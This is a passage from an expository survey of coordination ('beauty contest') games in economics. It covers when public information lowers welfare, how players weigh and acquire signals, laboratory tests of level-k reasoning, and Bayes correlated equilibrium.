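The harm is greater if society cares about the average action rather than each person's action, because averaging cancels the private errors but not the public error. With 100 players and equally precise signals, the average action is closest to θ when each player puts a weight of 0.99 on its private signal, but in equilibrium with r = 0.75 players put a weight of only about 0.2 on it.

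### How precise is public information?

The Economist reported the result under the headline "It's not always good to talk", and many readers took it as an argument against open central banks. Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, showed that the model mostly supports openness. A small improvement in the public signal can do harm only if the ratio of its precision to that of a single person's private signal is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). This limit is zero at r = 0.5 and r = 1, and it peaks at one eighth when r = 0.75. At r = 0.625 or 0.875, it is about one eleventh.

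Svensson considered this very unlikely. Central banks spend far more on studying the economy than any private person does, and Christina and David Romer had found the Federal Reserve's forecasts more accurate than private ones.

Choosing whether to publish a signal is different from choosing whether to improve it slightly. The loss is the same with and without a public signal when α = (2r − 1)β. At r = 0.75, this is half the private precision, as the table shows. Since 2r − 1 is always below 1, a public signal at least as precise as a private one is always better than none. Svensson added that some public information always exists, so comparing publication with no public information makes secrecy look better than it is.

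Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted both conclusions but noted that the second threshold can be high when players care greatly about coordination. At r = 0.95, the threshold is 0.9 times the private precision, and a public signal half as precise as a private one raises the loss from 1 to 1.66.

They also argued that independent errors are the wrong assumption when a mistaken conventional wisdom has taken hold. In their example two players, with r = 0.5, see

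x_i = θ + ½z + ½ε_i,

where z is an error that they share. The central bank can obtain two signals, θ + ωz and θ + ε_c, where ω measures how far the shared error affects the bank. All the errors have variance 1. The bank can publish its best estimate from both signals or publish only the second signal.

With ω = 1, the players' expected squared error is 0.389 if the bank publishes the best estimate and 0.347 if it publishes the second signal, even though the best estimate has the lower error variance (0.5, compared with 1). The best estimate and the private signals both contain ½z, so no weighting of the two can remove any of this shared error. The second signal does not contain z, so players who combine it with their own signals reduce the effect of z by nearly half.

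Svensson had already answered this example in his comment. He thought ω = ½ more sensible, since ω would take this value if the bank collected and averaged many private signals. In that case, publishing the best estimate lowers the squared error to 0.2. The formula in the reply implies that publishing the best estimate is the worse of the two kinds of publication only if ω exceeds about 0.81. Both kinds are better than silence when ω is ½ or 1, because the squared error without a public signal is 0.5.

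Morris and colleagues also raised a concern that the model leaves out. A central bank watches markets for clues about the economy, but the more it shapes what people believe, the less it can learn from their behaviour.

### Equilibrium and efficient use of information

Other economists had found that public information always helps in models whose best responses have the same form as those in the beauty contest. Angeletos and Pavan explained the disagreement by asking how society would want people to use their information. They treated the players as a team in Radner's sense, with total payoff as the common goal, and called the team's best rule the efficient use of information.

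Errors in the signals have two effects on actions. Errors in the public signal move the average action away from its full-information level, which Angeletos and Pavan call volatility. Errors in the private signals spread individual actions around the average, which they call dispersion. If every player puts the weight b on its private signal, and actions would equal θ under full information, volatility is (1 − b)²/α and dispersion is b²/β. Suppose society's loss is c_V times volatility plus c_D times dispersion. It is smallest when

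b/(1 − b) = (c_V/c_D)(β/α).

In equilibrium b/(1 − b) = (1 − r)(β/α). The equilibrium is therefore efficient if 1 − r equals c_V/c_D. Otherwise, the efficient rule is what players would choose if their interaction coefficient were

r* = 1 − c_V/c_D

instead of r. Angeletos and Pavan call r* the socially optimal degree of coordination. It is high when society dislikes dispersion more than volatility. Players overuse the public signal if r is above r* and underuse it if r is below r*.

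| Setting | r | r* |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest | positive | 0 |
| Investment that raises the return on others' investment | positive | 2r |
| Prices set by firms with differentiated products in Keynesian models | positive | above r |
| Many small producers who choose output before demand is known | negative | r |

In the beauty contest, society cares equally about both kinds of error, so r* is zero. In the investment example, each investor's return rises with average investment. Investors consider how others' investment affects their own return but ignore how their investment affects others' returns, so society wants them to coordinate twice as strongly as they do. Volatility is high but not excessive, and better public information always raises welfare. In the Keynesian models, random differences between the prices of similar products distort what people buy. Dispersion therefore lowers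 welfare, which raises r* above r.

The formulas also show how large the gap between r and r* must be before information does harm. When the players would choose correctly under full information, replacing r* = 0 in the earlier calculation with a general r* shows that the loss rises with α exactly when

α/β < (1 − r)[1 − 2(1 − r)/(1 − r*)].

Better public information can do harm only if r is more than halfway from r* to 1. In the beauty contest, where r* = 0, this is Morris and Shin's requirement that r exceed one half. By the same calculation, better private information can do harm only if r* is more than halfway from r to 1.

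If r = r*, the loss simplifies to 1/(α/c_V + β/c_D), which falls whenever either signal becomes more precise. An extra unit of public precision is then worth c_D/c_V, or 1/(1 − r), times as much as an extra unit of private precision. This ratio is 2 at r = 0.5 and 1/2 at r = −1.

Angeletos and Pavan distinguish the accuracy of information, the precision of a player's estimate, from its commonality, the correlation between two players' estimation errors. In the present model, accuracy is α + β and commonality is α/(α + β), and a more precise public signal raises both. If the players would choose correctly under full information, greater accuracy always helps, so public information can do harm only by making errors more correlated.

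Even accuracy can do harm if the players would choose wrongly under full information. Suppose investors earn a private return of θ on each unit they invest, but the return to society is only (1 − g)θ, perhaps because market power or some other distortion drives part of θ. Investing a_i costs ½a_i², and r is zero, so each investor chooses its estimate of θ. If that estimate has variance V, its covariance with θ is also V, and information changes average welfare by

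(1 − g)V − ½V = (½ − g)V.

When g is above one half, any information about θ, public or private, reduces welfare. Angeletos and Pavan suggest that central banks should therefore consider what causes booms and recessions, as well as how strongly people want to coordinate. News about changes in productivity helps, but news about changes in distortions may not.

### Eight types of game

Comparing r with r* does not give a complete list of the games in which information does harm. Ui and Yoshizawa (2015), in *Characterizing social value of information*, obtained a necessary and sufficient condition by writing welfare in terms of actions alone. Multiply the best-response equation by a_i and take expected values. With everything measured from its mean, this gives

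Var(a_i) = (1 − r)Cov(θ, a_i) + rCov(a_i, a_j).

Whenever welfare contains the covariance of actions with the state, this equation can replace it with the variance and covariance of the actions themselves. Welfare in any symmetric game with quadratic payoffs is then a constant plus

p[Var(a_i) − Cov(a_i, a_j)] + qCov(a_i, a_j),

where p and q depend only on the payoffs. The term in square brackets is the part of the variance that is specific to each player. The covariance is the part that players share. It rises with the precision of either signal, while the player-specific part can fall when players become better informed, because their actions become more alike. Information is therefore most likely to do harm when p is large relative to q.

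Ui and Yoshizawa sort games into eight types. The table gives the four in which p is positive or zero.

| Type | Condition | Better public information | Better private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | q > 0, (1 − r)p/q at most 1.5 | always helps | always helps |
| II | q > 0, (1 − r)p/q between 1.5 and 2 | can do harm | always helps |
| III | q > 0, (1 − r)p/q above 2 | can do harm | can do harm |
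| IV | q zero or negative, p > 0 | always does harm | can do harm |

Reversing the signs of p and q gives the other four types, and "helps" and "does harm" change places.

For the beauty contest, (1 − r)p/q equals 1 + r, so the game is type I up to r = 0.5 and type II above it. For firms that choose quantities, profit rises with the variance of output, so p = q and the expression equals 1 − r. If n firms sell identical goods at constant unit cost, r is −½ for each rival, or −(n − 1)/2 in total. The game is therefore type I with two firms, type II with three, and type III with four or more.

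Four quantity-setting firms can earn less when their private forecasts improve, even if they share no information. With no public signal, their profit from responding to demand is proportional to κ/(1 + 1.5κ)², which is highest at κ = 2/3. Perfect forecasts (κ = 1) would leave this profit 4% below its maximum. Total surplus, which includes the benefit to consumers, always rises with better information in this market, whatever the number of firms.

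Angeletos and Pavan concluded that better private information always raises total profits in large markets, whether firms choose quantities or prices. Ui and Yoshizawa found errors in the proofs. In one of their examples with price-setting firms, profits fall as private information becomes more precise, as long as it is less than one eighth as precise as the public signal and the prior combined.

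In a contribution game, the effect of information can depend on what is uncertain. Suppose n people contribute to a public good that benefits all of them equally. If they are uncertain how much the good is worth, better information always raises welfare. If they are uncertain about the cost of contributing, better information always lowers welfare when there are at least three of them and has no effect when there are two. When costs rise, each person considers only their own benefit from the good, so total contributions fall n times as much as would be best for the group. The better people know the costs, the more often they overreact in this way.

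### How public is a signal?

Most real signals are neither fully public nor fully private, since two people who read the same central bank report may understand it differently. Myatt and Wallace (2012), in *Endogenous information acquisition in coordination games*, analysed a beauty contest with many sources of this kind, and Myatt and Wallace (2018), in *Information Use and Acquisition in Price-Setting Oligopolies*, used the same signals in a market. Player i receives from source k the signal

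x_ik = θ + η_k + ε_ik.

The sender's error η_k is in the source itself, so every player receives it. The receiver's error ε_ik arises when player i reads or interprets the source. Let v_k be the variance of the total error η_k + ε_ik, and let ρ_k be the correlation between two players' total errors from source k. The sender's error has variance ρ_kv_k and the receiver's error (1 − ρ_k)v_k. A fully public source has ρ_k = 1 and a fully private one has ρ_k = 0.

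To find the equilibrium, suppose the other players put weights w_k on the sources. The weights add up to 1, because nobody has any other information about θ. The receivers' errors cancel in the average action, which is θ plus the sum of w_kη_k. If player i uses weights w′_k, which also add up to 1, the expected squared distance between its action and its target (1 − r)θ + rā is the sum over all sources of

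(w′_k − rw_k)²ρ_kv_k + (w′_k)²(1 − ρ_k)v_k.

The best weights make the effect of a small increase in weight the same for every source, since otherwise player i could gain by shifting weight between sources. So (w′_k − rw_k)ρ_kv_k + w′_k(1 − ρ_k)v_k has the same value for all k. In a symmetric equilibrium w′_k = w_k, and this expression becomes w_kv_k(1 − rρ_k). Hence w_k is proportional to

(1/v_k)/(1 − rρ_k),

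which is the source's precision divided by one minus r times its correlation. With one public and one private source, the weights are in the ratio α/(1 − r) to β, as Morris and Shin found.

For three equally precise sources that differ only in correlation, the weights are as follows.

| Correlation ρ_k | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
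| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

A more public source can also outweigh a more precise one. At r = 0.5, a fully public source with precision 0.6 gets more weight than a fully private source with precision 1. From 2012, experimenters tested whether people use signals as these formulas predict.

In the 2018 paper, Myatt and Wallace apply the rule to firms that set prices and sell product ranges of different sizes. A small firm has little influence on the average price, so it cares more about predicting other firms' prices and relies more on public sources than a large firm does. Later work on networks lets each pair of players have its own interaction coefficient.

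### Paying attention

The correlation between signals can depend on what players do. In Myatt and Wallace's 2012 model, each source has an accuracy, which depends on the sender's error, and a clarity, which measures how easily players can understand it. Giving a source more attention reduces the receiver's error.

Suppose the sender's error has variance u_k and the receiver's error has variance h_k/z_k, where z_k is the player's attention to source k. Attention costs C per unit. If the player puts weight w_k on the source, its best attention is w_k√(h_k/C), and the cost of this attention plus the loss from the remaining receiver's error is 2w_k√(Ch_k). Choosing the weights as before gives

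w_k = [m − √(Ch_k)]/[(1 − r)u_k],

where m is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. If this expression is negative, the player ignores the source. Whether a source gets any attention therefore depends on its clarity and not on its accuracy. The first unit of weight on an inaccurate source adds almost no error, because the loss from the sender's error grows with the square of the weight, but the player must pay for clarity from the start.

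For example, suppose source 1 is clear but inaccurate (h = 1, u = 4), source 2 is accurate but hard to understand (h = 9, u = 1), and C = 0.25. When r = 0, players put a weight of 0.4 on source 1 and 0.6 on source 2. When r = 0.5, these weights are reversed. When r is 0.75 or higher, players ignore source 2, even though its sender knows much more.

Attention also changes how public the sources are. As r rises from 0 to 0.5, players read source 1 more carefully and source 2 less carefully. The correlation between what two players receive therefore rises from 0.76 to 0.83 for source 1 and falls from 0.29 to 0.21 for source 2. The wish to coordinate leads players to give public sources more attention, which makes those sources even more public.

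### Knowing what others know

Hellwig and Veldkamp (2009), in *Knowing What Others Know*, showed that when players choose what to learn, those who want to do what others do also want to know what others know. Those who want to do the opposite prefer to have different information.

Suppose θ has mean 0 and variance 1, and any player can learn it exactly by paying a price C. If a share f of the players buys the information, the others choose 0 and the buyers choose

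a = (1 − r)θ/(1 − rf).

A buyer hits its target exactly. A player who doesn't buy misses the target by this amount, so the value of buying is

[(1 − r)/(1 − rf)]².

With r = 0.5, the information is worth 0.25 to a player if nobody else buys it and 1 if everybody else does. If the others don't know θ, a player who does makes little use of it, because they still want to stay close to the others' actions. If everyone else knows θ, their actions move with it, and an uninformed player matches neither θ nor those actions. At any price between 0.25 and 1, there is one equilibrium in which everybody buys and another in which nobody does. At a price of 0.5 there is also a third, in which 59% buy, but it is unstable, because if slightly more people bought, everyone would want to. In Hellwig and Veldkamp's analysis, such a range of prices exists whenever r is positive.

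When r is negative, the value of information falls as more players buy it, and there is only one equilibrium. With r = −0.5, the information is worth 2.25 to a lone buyer and 1 when everyone has it. At a price of 1.5, about 45% of players buy.

When r is positive, a small change in the price of a signal or in people's expectations can switch the whole population from uninformed to informed, and the average action then suddenly starts to follow the state. But Hellwig and Veldkamp note that the multiple equilibria depend on players facing a discrete choice, such as whether to buy a signal.

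To see why, return to Morris and Shin's signals and let each player choose any private precision β at a cost of Cβ. If the others have precision β, player i's target moves by

t = (1 − r)(α + β)/[α + β(1 − r)]

for each unit by which θ differs from the public signal. Player i's best choice is a total precision of t/√C. When r is positive, t rises with the others' precision, so players still want to know more when others know more. But the conditions now have only one solution in which everyone chooses the same precision:

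β = 1/√C − α/(1 − r),

or zero if this is negative. If others learn slightly more, each player also wants to learn slightly more, but by too little to start a chain reaction.

Szkup and Trevino report that wanting to act alike always leads players to want to learn alike in games with linear best responses of this kind, but does so only under certain conditions in global games, where players with noisy private signals choose between two actions, such as attacking a currency or not. Players in these models can only adjust the noise in their own signals. Denti (2016) calls this information choice "rigid" and studies players who can also choose to learn about each other's information.

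Morris and Shin had also asked whether public information discourages people from gathering their own. The formula for β shows that it does, because each extra unit of public precision reduces private precision by 1/(1 − r) units. With r = 0.5, the reduction is two units, so players' estimates become less precise. With C = 0.04, raising α from 1 to 1.5 lowers β from 3 to 2, and the expected squared error in actions rises from 0.28 to 0.32. But each player spends 0.08 on private information instead of 0.12, and the average loss, including this cost, falls from 0.26 to 0.24. With a constant cost per unit of precision, the saving always exceeds the harm from less accurate actions. If each extra unit costs more than the last, public information crowds out less private information and can again reduce welfare.

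## Laboratory tests of the predicted weights

Players in Morris and Shin's model give a public signal extra weight because they reason about what other players believe. Experimenters can test whether real people do the same. Because the experimenters draw the state and the signals themselves, they know exactly which weight the equilibrium predicts.

### Two equally precise signals

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, ran such a game with 288 subjects, mostly students in Strasbourg, for 50 rounds. In each round the computer paired subjects at random and drew θ between 50 and 450. Both members of a pair saw a public signal y, and each also saw a private signal x_i. The errors were uniform rather than normal, with every value between −10 and 10 equally likely. In one treatment a subject earned

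200 − (a_i − θ)² − (a_i − a_j)²

points, which makes r = 0.5. Other treatments weighted the two losses differently, giving r = 0, 0.25 and 1.

The prediction is the same with uniform errors as with normal ones. A subject who has seen both signals knows that θ lies within 10 of each. Every value in the overlap is equally likely, so the best estimate is the midpoint, (x_i + y)/2. Two equally precise normal signals give the same estimate, with κ = 0.5. The equilibrium weight on the public signal is therefore 1/(2 − r), except near the ends of the range of θ.

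Reaching this weight by introspection takes an endless chain of expectations about expectations, and people seldom follow such chains far. *Level-k Reasoning in a Generalized Beauty Contest* (Shapiro, Shi and Zillante, 2011) describes the classic evidence, which comes from a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random, with an average of 50, picks 33, and a player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. The only equilibrium is 0, but most subjects stop after one to three steps. In the theory of level-k reasoning, a level-k player assumes that everyone else is at level k − 1 and plays the best response.

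In Cornand and Heinemann's version, a level-1 player ignores the partner and chooses its estimate of θ. If b_k is the weight that level k puts on the private signal, the next level uses

b_{k+1} = (1 − r + rb_k)κ.

These are the repeated best responses from Başar's uniqueness proof, stopped early. Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by rκ. At r = 0.5 this factor is one quarter, and the weight on the public signal rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and then 0.656, approaching the equilibrium weight of 0.667. The table compares these predictions with the average weights in the twelve main sessions.

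| r | Equilibrium weight on y | Level-2 weight | Observed, first half | Observed, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 (five rounds only) | – |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

When only θ mattered, subjects weighted the signals equally, as they should. When the partner's action mattered too, they gave more weight to the public signal, and 38% wrote without prompting that it was more informative about the other person's decision. But they gave it less weight than the equilibrium requires, and for r = 0.25 and 0.5 less than even level 2 requires. In these two treatments, practice did not bring them closer to equilibrium.

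At r = 1 the state is irrelevant, and a pair does best when both choose y. Subjects still gave their private signals some weight. When this treatment came last in a session, the weight on y was about 0.8 from the start, so experience with other treatments seems to help.

Cornand and Heinemann also asked some subjects, early in the session, to estimate θ and then to estimate their partner's estimate. The second answer should put a weight of 0.75 on y, because the partner's private signal is uncertain, but subjects put 0.57 on it. In 22 of 24 groups, subjects gave y less weight than predicted even by a model that includes this error and assumes unlimited reasoning, so Cornand and Heinemann conclude that subjects also stop reasoning early.

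The mistakes cost subjects little. At r = 0.5, a subject who gave y a weight of 0.56 instead of 0.67, against a partner playing the equilibrium, lost about 1.5 points a round on average, or less than half a cent. Subjects earned about €24 for 90 minutes, almost regardless of how well they reasoned about the weights. People with substantial sums at risk might think harder or hire someone to work out the weights for them.

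### Do individuals follow a level?

An average that lies between level 1 and level 2 does not show that anybody reasons at either level. Shapiro and colleagues looked at individuals. Their 90 subjects played in groups of four for up to 60 rounds, with r ranging from 0.15 to 0.95, and earned

2000 − (1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(a_i − m)²

points a round, where m was the average action of the other three (half of it in some treatments). The errors were normal with standard deviation 60. Subjects did not know this, but the instructions told them that the average of the two signals was the best guess of θ.

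With one private and one public signal and the full average as the target, the equilibrium weight on the public signal is 0.67 at r = 0.5, 0.83 at r = 0.8 and 0.95 at r = 0.95. The gaps that Shapiro and colleagues report imply average weights of about 0.64, 0.64 and 0.63, so subjects hardly responded to a large rise in the value of coordination. But these averages are noisy, because each action is divided by the distance between the signals, which magnifies small errors when the signals are close together.

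Shapiro and colleagues then counted how often a subject stayed close to some level of reasoning for five rounds in a row. At r = 0.95 the figure was 17%. The most common pattern they could identify across all values of r was choosing one's estimate of θ, which is level 1 in Cornand and Heinemann's numbering.

The theory did much better when both signals were public and subjects had to match half the average, which brings the game close to the original guessing game. At r = 0.95, 86% of the five-round blocks fitted a level, most often level 2 or 3. A related model, in which players believe the others are a mix of lower levels, left 6% of behaviour unexplained in this treatment, compared with 87% when signals were private and the target was the full average.

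Level-k reasoning predicts the direction of the average error in coordination games with private signals, but it does not describe most of the people who make that error. A person's level also does not seem to be a fixed trait. Georganas, Healy and Weber found in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* that subjects' levels were fairly consistent within one family of similar games but virtually uncorrelated across games in another.

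### Signals of unequal precision

Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014), in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, varied how accurate the public signal was. Their 108 subjects, mostly students in Lyon, played in groups of six for 30 rounds. The private error was uniform between −10 and 10, and the public error was uniform with a limit of 5, 10 or 20. In each round a subject first estimated θ, earning 200 minus the squared error, and then chose an action. For r = 0.5 the action earned

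350 − (a_i − θ)² − (a_i − m)²

points, where m is again the average action of the others. For r = 0.85 it earned 400 − 1.5(a_i − θ)² − 8.5(a_i − m)². The table gives the average weights on the public signal, with the prediction first and the observed weight second.

| Limit of public error | Estimate of θ | Action, r = 0.5 | Action, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.86 |
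| 10 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.09 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.48 | 0.39 / 0.61 |

Subjects adjusted their weights in the predicted direction but by too little, and the largest errors appear even in their estimates, which involve no coordination. Level-k reasoning cannot produce these errors. When the public signal is poor and r = 0.85, successive levels raise its weight from 0.09 to at most 0.39, but subjects gave it 0.61. If level-k reasoning starts from the weights subjects used in their own estimates, level 2 is consistent with their actions in five of the six cases.

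The uniform distribution may explain part of the subjects' error. If the public error can be as large as 20, the public signal rules out values that the private signal allows only when the two signals are more than 10 apart. The best estimate is therefore x_i in half of all cases, and in the rest it gives the public signal a weight of at most one third, which is why the predicted weight on the public signal is so low. With normal errors of the same variances, the best weights on the private and public signals would be 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.91 and 0.09, and so closer to the observed 0.72 and 0.36. The experiment cannot distinguish subjects who misjudge precision from subjects who apply a rule that suits more familiar kinds of error.

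The two Cornand experiments suggest opposite answers to whether public information can do harm. Cornand and Heinemann proved that if Morris and Shin's players all reasoned at level 2, a more precise public signal would never lower welfare. In the worst case of the earlier table (r = 0.75 and a public signal one eighth as precise as a private one), the welfare loss falls from 1.33 in equilibrium to 0.94 at level 2, slightly below the 1.00 without a public signal. But a public signal can do harm only if it is much less precise than the private ones, and Cornand and Heinemann tested only signals of equal precision.

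Cornand and Baeriswyl tested an inaccurate public signal, and their subjects overused it. If every subject applied the observed average weight of 0.61 in every round, the expected squared distance between actions and θ would be about 55, compared with 33 if they chose their private signals. Even at r = 0.5, where public information always helps in the normal model, the observed weight of 0.48 gives about 40. Cornand and Baeriswyl suggest that it may be better not to publish inaccurate information. They report that an unpublished 2012 experiment by Donald Dale and John Morgan also found that subjects put inefficiently high weight on an inaccurate public signal.

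### Buying private signals

The most recent of these experiments used normal signals throughout. Szkup and Trevino (2023), in *Uncovering Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, had 466 students play for 40 rounds, alone or in pairs. The state had a standard deviation of 18 and the public error one of either 1 or 15. Subjects bought a private signal whose error had a standard deviation of 10, 6, 2 or 0.5, at a cost of 1, 2.5, 6 or 12 points. In pairs they then earned

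100 − (1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(a_i − a_j)²

points, with r = 0.25 or 0.75.

Subjects most often bought the equilibrium signal, which was the cheapest one when the public signal was precise and the one with standard deviation 2 when the public signal was poor. Public information therefore crowded out private information, as theory predicts. But many subjects bought too much information. With the precise public signal, a subject playing alone who chose standard deviation 2 instead of 10 paid five extra points to lower the expected squared error from 0.99 to 0.80.

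Subjects playing alone used their signals almost as Bayes' rule prescribes, but those playing in pairs relied far too much on their private signals, especially if they had bought precise ones. At r = 0.25, with the precise public signal, the equilibrium weight on a private signal is below 0.01 if both players buy the cheapest one and 0.16 if both buy one with standard deviation 2.

In one further treatment, subjects knew that their partner was a computer playing optimally. The overuse persisted, so doubts about other people's rationality do not explain it. In another, subjects received the best estimate of their partner's private signal, and the overuse shrank drastically but did not disappear. Estimating what the other player has seen, for which the two-firm game uses λ, therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Shapiro and colleagues had found no such problem when they asked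 subjects to estimate the average private signal of the others, but their subjects already knew how to estimate θ from the two signals, and the two estimates are the same.

Szkup and Trevino's subjects lost almost nothing by overusing private signals and significantly more by buying too much information. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) let subjects choose how much attention to give each source. The subjects reacted less to public disclosures than theory predicts, which the paper attributes to both inattention and limited reasoning.

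### Changing only the correlation

In Cornand and Heinemann's game, the two signals were equally informative about θ and differed only in whether the partner also saw them. Any weight above 0.5 on y, the shared signal, is therefore a response to correlation. At r = 0.5 the predicted extra weight was 0.17, but in the main sessions it was between 0.06 and 0.09.

Shapiro and colleagues made the second signal private for some groups and public for others, and kept the target at half the average. This changes only the correlation, but the equilibrium weight on that signal moves by at most 0.05. With private signals, individual choices were on average at least 0.23 away from equilibrium, so the comparison has little power.

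The clearest test comes from a market. Bayona, Brandts and Vives (2016), in *Information Frictions and Market Power*, had 144 students compete by submitting supply schedules, as in Vives's model, in markets of three sellers that changed every round for 25 rounds. A seller's profit was

(p − θ_i)a_i − ½ca_i²,

where p is the price, θ_i is the seller's own cost per unit and c is a constant. Costs and signal errors were normal, and the error variance was 0.36 times the variance of costs. In one treatment the sellers' costs were uncorrelated, and in the other their correlation was 0.6. A signal was equally informative about its owner's cost in both (κ = 0.74), but λ rose from 0 to 0.44.

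In Vives's model, correlated costs make sellers wary of high prices. By Bayona and colleagues' formula, this should increase the amount by which a seller can raise the price by withholding one unit from c to about 4.4c, but the experiment found no significant increase. With uncorrelated costs, behaviour was close to equilibrium, and the best-fitting mixture of types classed 91% of subjects as equilibrium players. With correlated costs, it classed only 5% as equilibrium players. About 46% acted as if the price carried no information about costs, and 48% as if their own offers could not move the price.

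Telling 24 further subjects the expected value of their own and their rivals' costs, given their signal, made little difference. When signals were much noisier, correlation significantly raised market power, though by far less than the roughly fourfold increase that theory again predicts. Bayona and colleagues suggest that sellers may pay more attention to the price when their own signal gives them little information.

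Subjects respond to correlation weakly when they can see that a signal is shared, and hardly at all when they have to infer it from a price. Much of the market power that reduces welfare in Vives's model may therefore not materialise. Bayona and colleagues infer that high prices in real markets with correlated costs and precise signals would point to some kind of collusion rather than cautious bidding.

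That inference assumes that professional bidders read prices no better than students do after two hours of practice. Bayona and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with experienced subjects and professional traders, who might learn to read the price and so gain the market power that the students missed. They also required every schedule to be a straight line, so their experiment tests the predicted slope but not whether people would choose a linear rule. Cornand and Baeriswyl also restricted choices, allowing only points between the two signals. Cornand and Heinemann allowed choices outside that interval, and about one in seven fell there, where no weighted average of the signals can lie.

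## Outcomes possible under any signals, 2013–2015

Unlike experimenters, economists who study firms or investors usually don't know what information their subjects have, because most of it leaves no record. Every equilibrium so far depended on a particular information structure, and even a shared error in two forecasts changed it. In 2013 Bergemann and Morris fixed only the payoffs and the distribution of the state, and asked which outcomes could occur in equilibrium under some signals or other. An outcome here is a joint distribution of the state and everyone's actions. No assumption about what the players know can produce an outcome outside this set.

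### A mediator who recommends actions

Because nobody could check every information structure in turn, Bergemann and Morris imagine a mediator who sees the state, draws an action for every player from a joint distribution that may depend on the state, and privately tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player, knowing only the distribution and their own recommended action, has a reason to choose a different action. Economists call this requirement obedience.

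*Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to invest in a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. Investing earns 0.55 in a good market and loses 1 in a bad one, so a firm with no information stays out. Suppose the mediator recommends investing with probability p_G in a good market and p_B in a bad one. The firm follows this recommendation if its expected gain is at least as large as its expected loss, which requires 0.55p_G ≥ p_B. The mediator can therefore get the firm to invest in every good market and in up to 55% of bad ones. Depending on its signals, the firm may invest from 0 to 77.5% of the time.

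For any information structure and equilibrium, a mediator can replace each signal with a recommendation to take the action that signal leads to. Players may then know less, but an action that was best for every signal leading to it is also best on average over those signals, so they still obey. Conversely, recommendations that players would obey are themselves signals, and following them is an equilibrium. The Bayes correlated equilibria are therefore exactly the outcomes that some signals could produce. *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) characterises the possible outcomes when players already have certain signals and may see others.

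Robert Aumann used a similar device in 1974 for games in which nobody is uncertain about the state. In the new definition, the mediator knows θ even if no player does. Bergemann and Morris admit in their 2013 paper that this looks contrived as an assumption about a real mediator. The definition needs it because players' signals may depend on the state in any way.

### Three conditions on actions

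Bergemann and Morris apply the idea to a very large number of identical players whose best response is

a_i = rE_i[A] + sE_i[θ] + k,

where A is the average action, r is below 1, and k is a constant. The weight s, which has no subscript, measures how strongly players respond to the state and is not a signal. The form used so far has s = 1 − r and k = 0. Let θ have mean μ and standard deviation σ_θ. In a Bayes correlated equilibrium a player knows only its own action, so obedience requires

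a_i = rE[A|a_i] + sE[θ|a_i] + k

for every action that the mediator might recommend.

Taking the average of both sides over all recommendations gives the first condition. The average of a conditional expectation is the ordinary average, and A has the same mean as a_i, so

E[a_i] = (k + sμ)/(1 − r).

Signals do not appear in this formula, so the mean action is the same whatever players see, as in the two-firm game. The investing firm is different because it has only two choices, and its average choice depends heavily on its information.

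The second condition concerns how much actions vary. Multiplying the obedience equation by a_i and averaging, as Ui and Yoshizawa did with the best-response equation, gives

Var(a_i) = rCov(a_i, A) + sCov(a_i, θ),

with everything measured from its mean. Let σ_a be the standard deviation of an action, ρ_a the correlation between two players' actions, and ρ_aθ the correlation between an action and the state. In a large population, an action's covariance with the average is the same as its covariance with any one other player's action, ρ_aσ_a². Substituting this and dividing by σ_a gives

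σ_a = sσ_θρ_aθ/(1 − rρ_a).

The third condition comes from the average action, whose variance is ρ_aσ_a². Its correlation with θ is therefore ρ_aθ/√ρ_a. No correlation exceeds 1, so

ρ_aθ² ≤ ρ_a.

If every player's action follows the state closely, their actions must be similar to one another. The reverse does not hold, since players may all follow the same misleading report.

The interaction coefficient r appears in the second condition but not in the third, so it affects how much actions vary for a given pair of correlations but not which pairs are possible. The second condition also shows that actions cannot vary if they are uncorrelated with the state. For example, even players who care greatly about coordination will not follow a coin toss that they all see but that is unrelated to θ.

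For example, suppose r = s = 0.5, σ_θ = 1, and each player sees θ plus noise of variance 1. Then ρ_aθ is 0.71 throughout, as in the two-firm game.

| Correlation between noise terms | ρ_a | Variance of an action | Variance of the average action | Variance of actions around the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

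When the noise correlation rises from 0 to 0.5, the variance of the average action more than doubles, although nobody learns more about θ. Each action varies more, as in the two-firm game, and a larger share of that variation is common to everyone.

When actions are substitutes, these two effects conflict. With r = −0.5 and s = 1.5, the same change lowers the variance of each action but raises the variance of the average from 0.36 to 0.45. Bergemann and Morris show that a higher ρ_a raises the variance of the average as long as rρ_a is above −1. When r is below −1, the variance of each action is highest at ρ_a = ρ_aθ² = −1/r. This outcome requires noisy private signals, which affects which signals are best for firms.

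Players' actions differ most when players are moderately well informed. They all choose the same action if none of them knows anything about θ or if all of them know θ. The variance of actions around the average action peaks at ρ_a = ρ_aθ² = 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the peak variance is 0.125 and occurs when private signals remove two thirds of the uncertainty about θ.

With few players, the first two conditions are unchanged if A is the average action of the others. The third is weaker because two players' actions can be negatively correlated, whereas the players in a large population cannot all have opposite errors. For two players, the third condition becomes ρ_a ≥ 2ρ_aθ² − 1. For instance, if their noise terms have variance 3 and are exact opposites, ρ_aθ² is 0.25 and ρ_a is −0.5.

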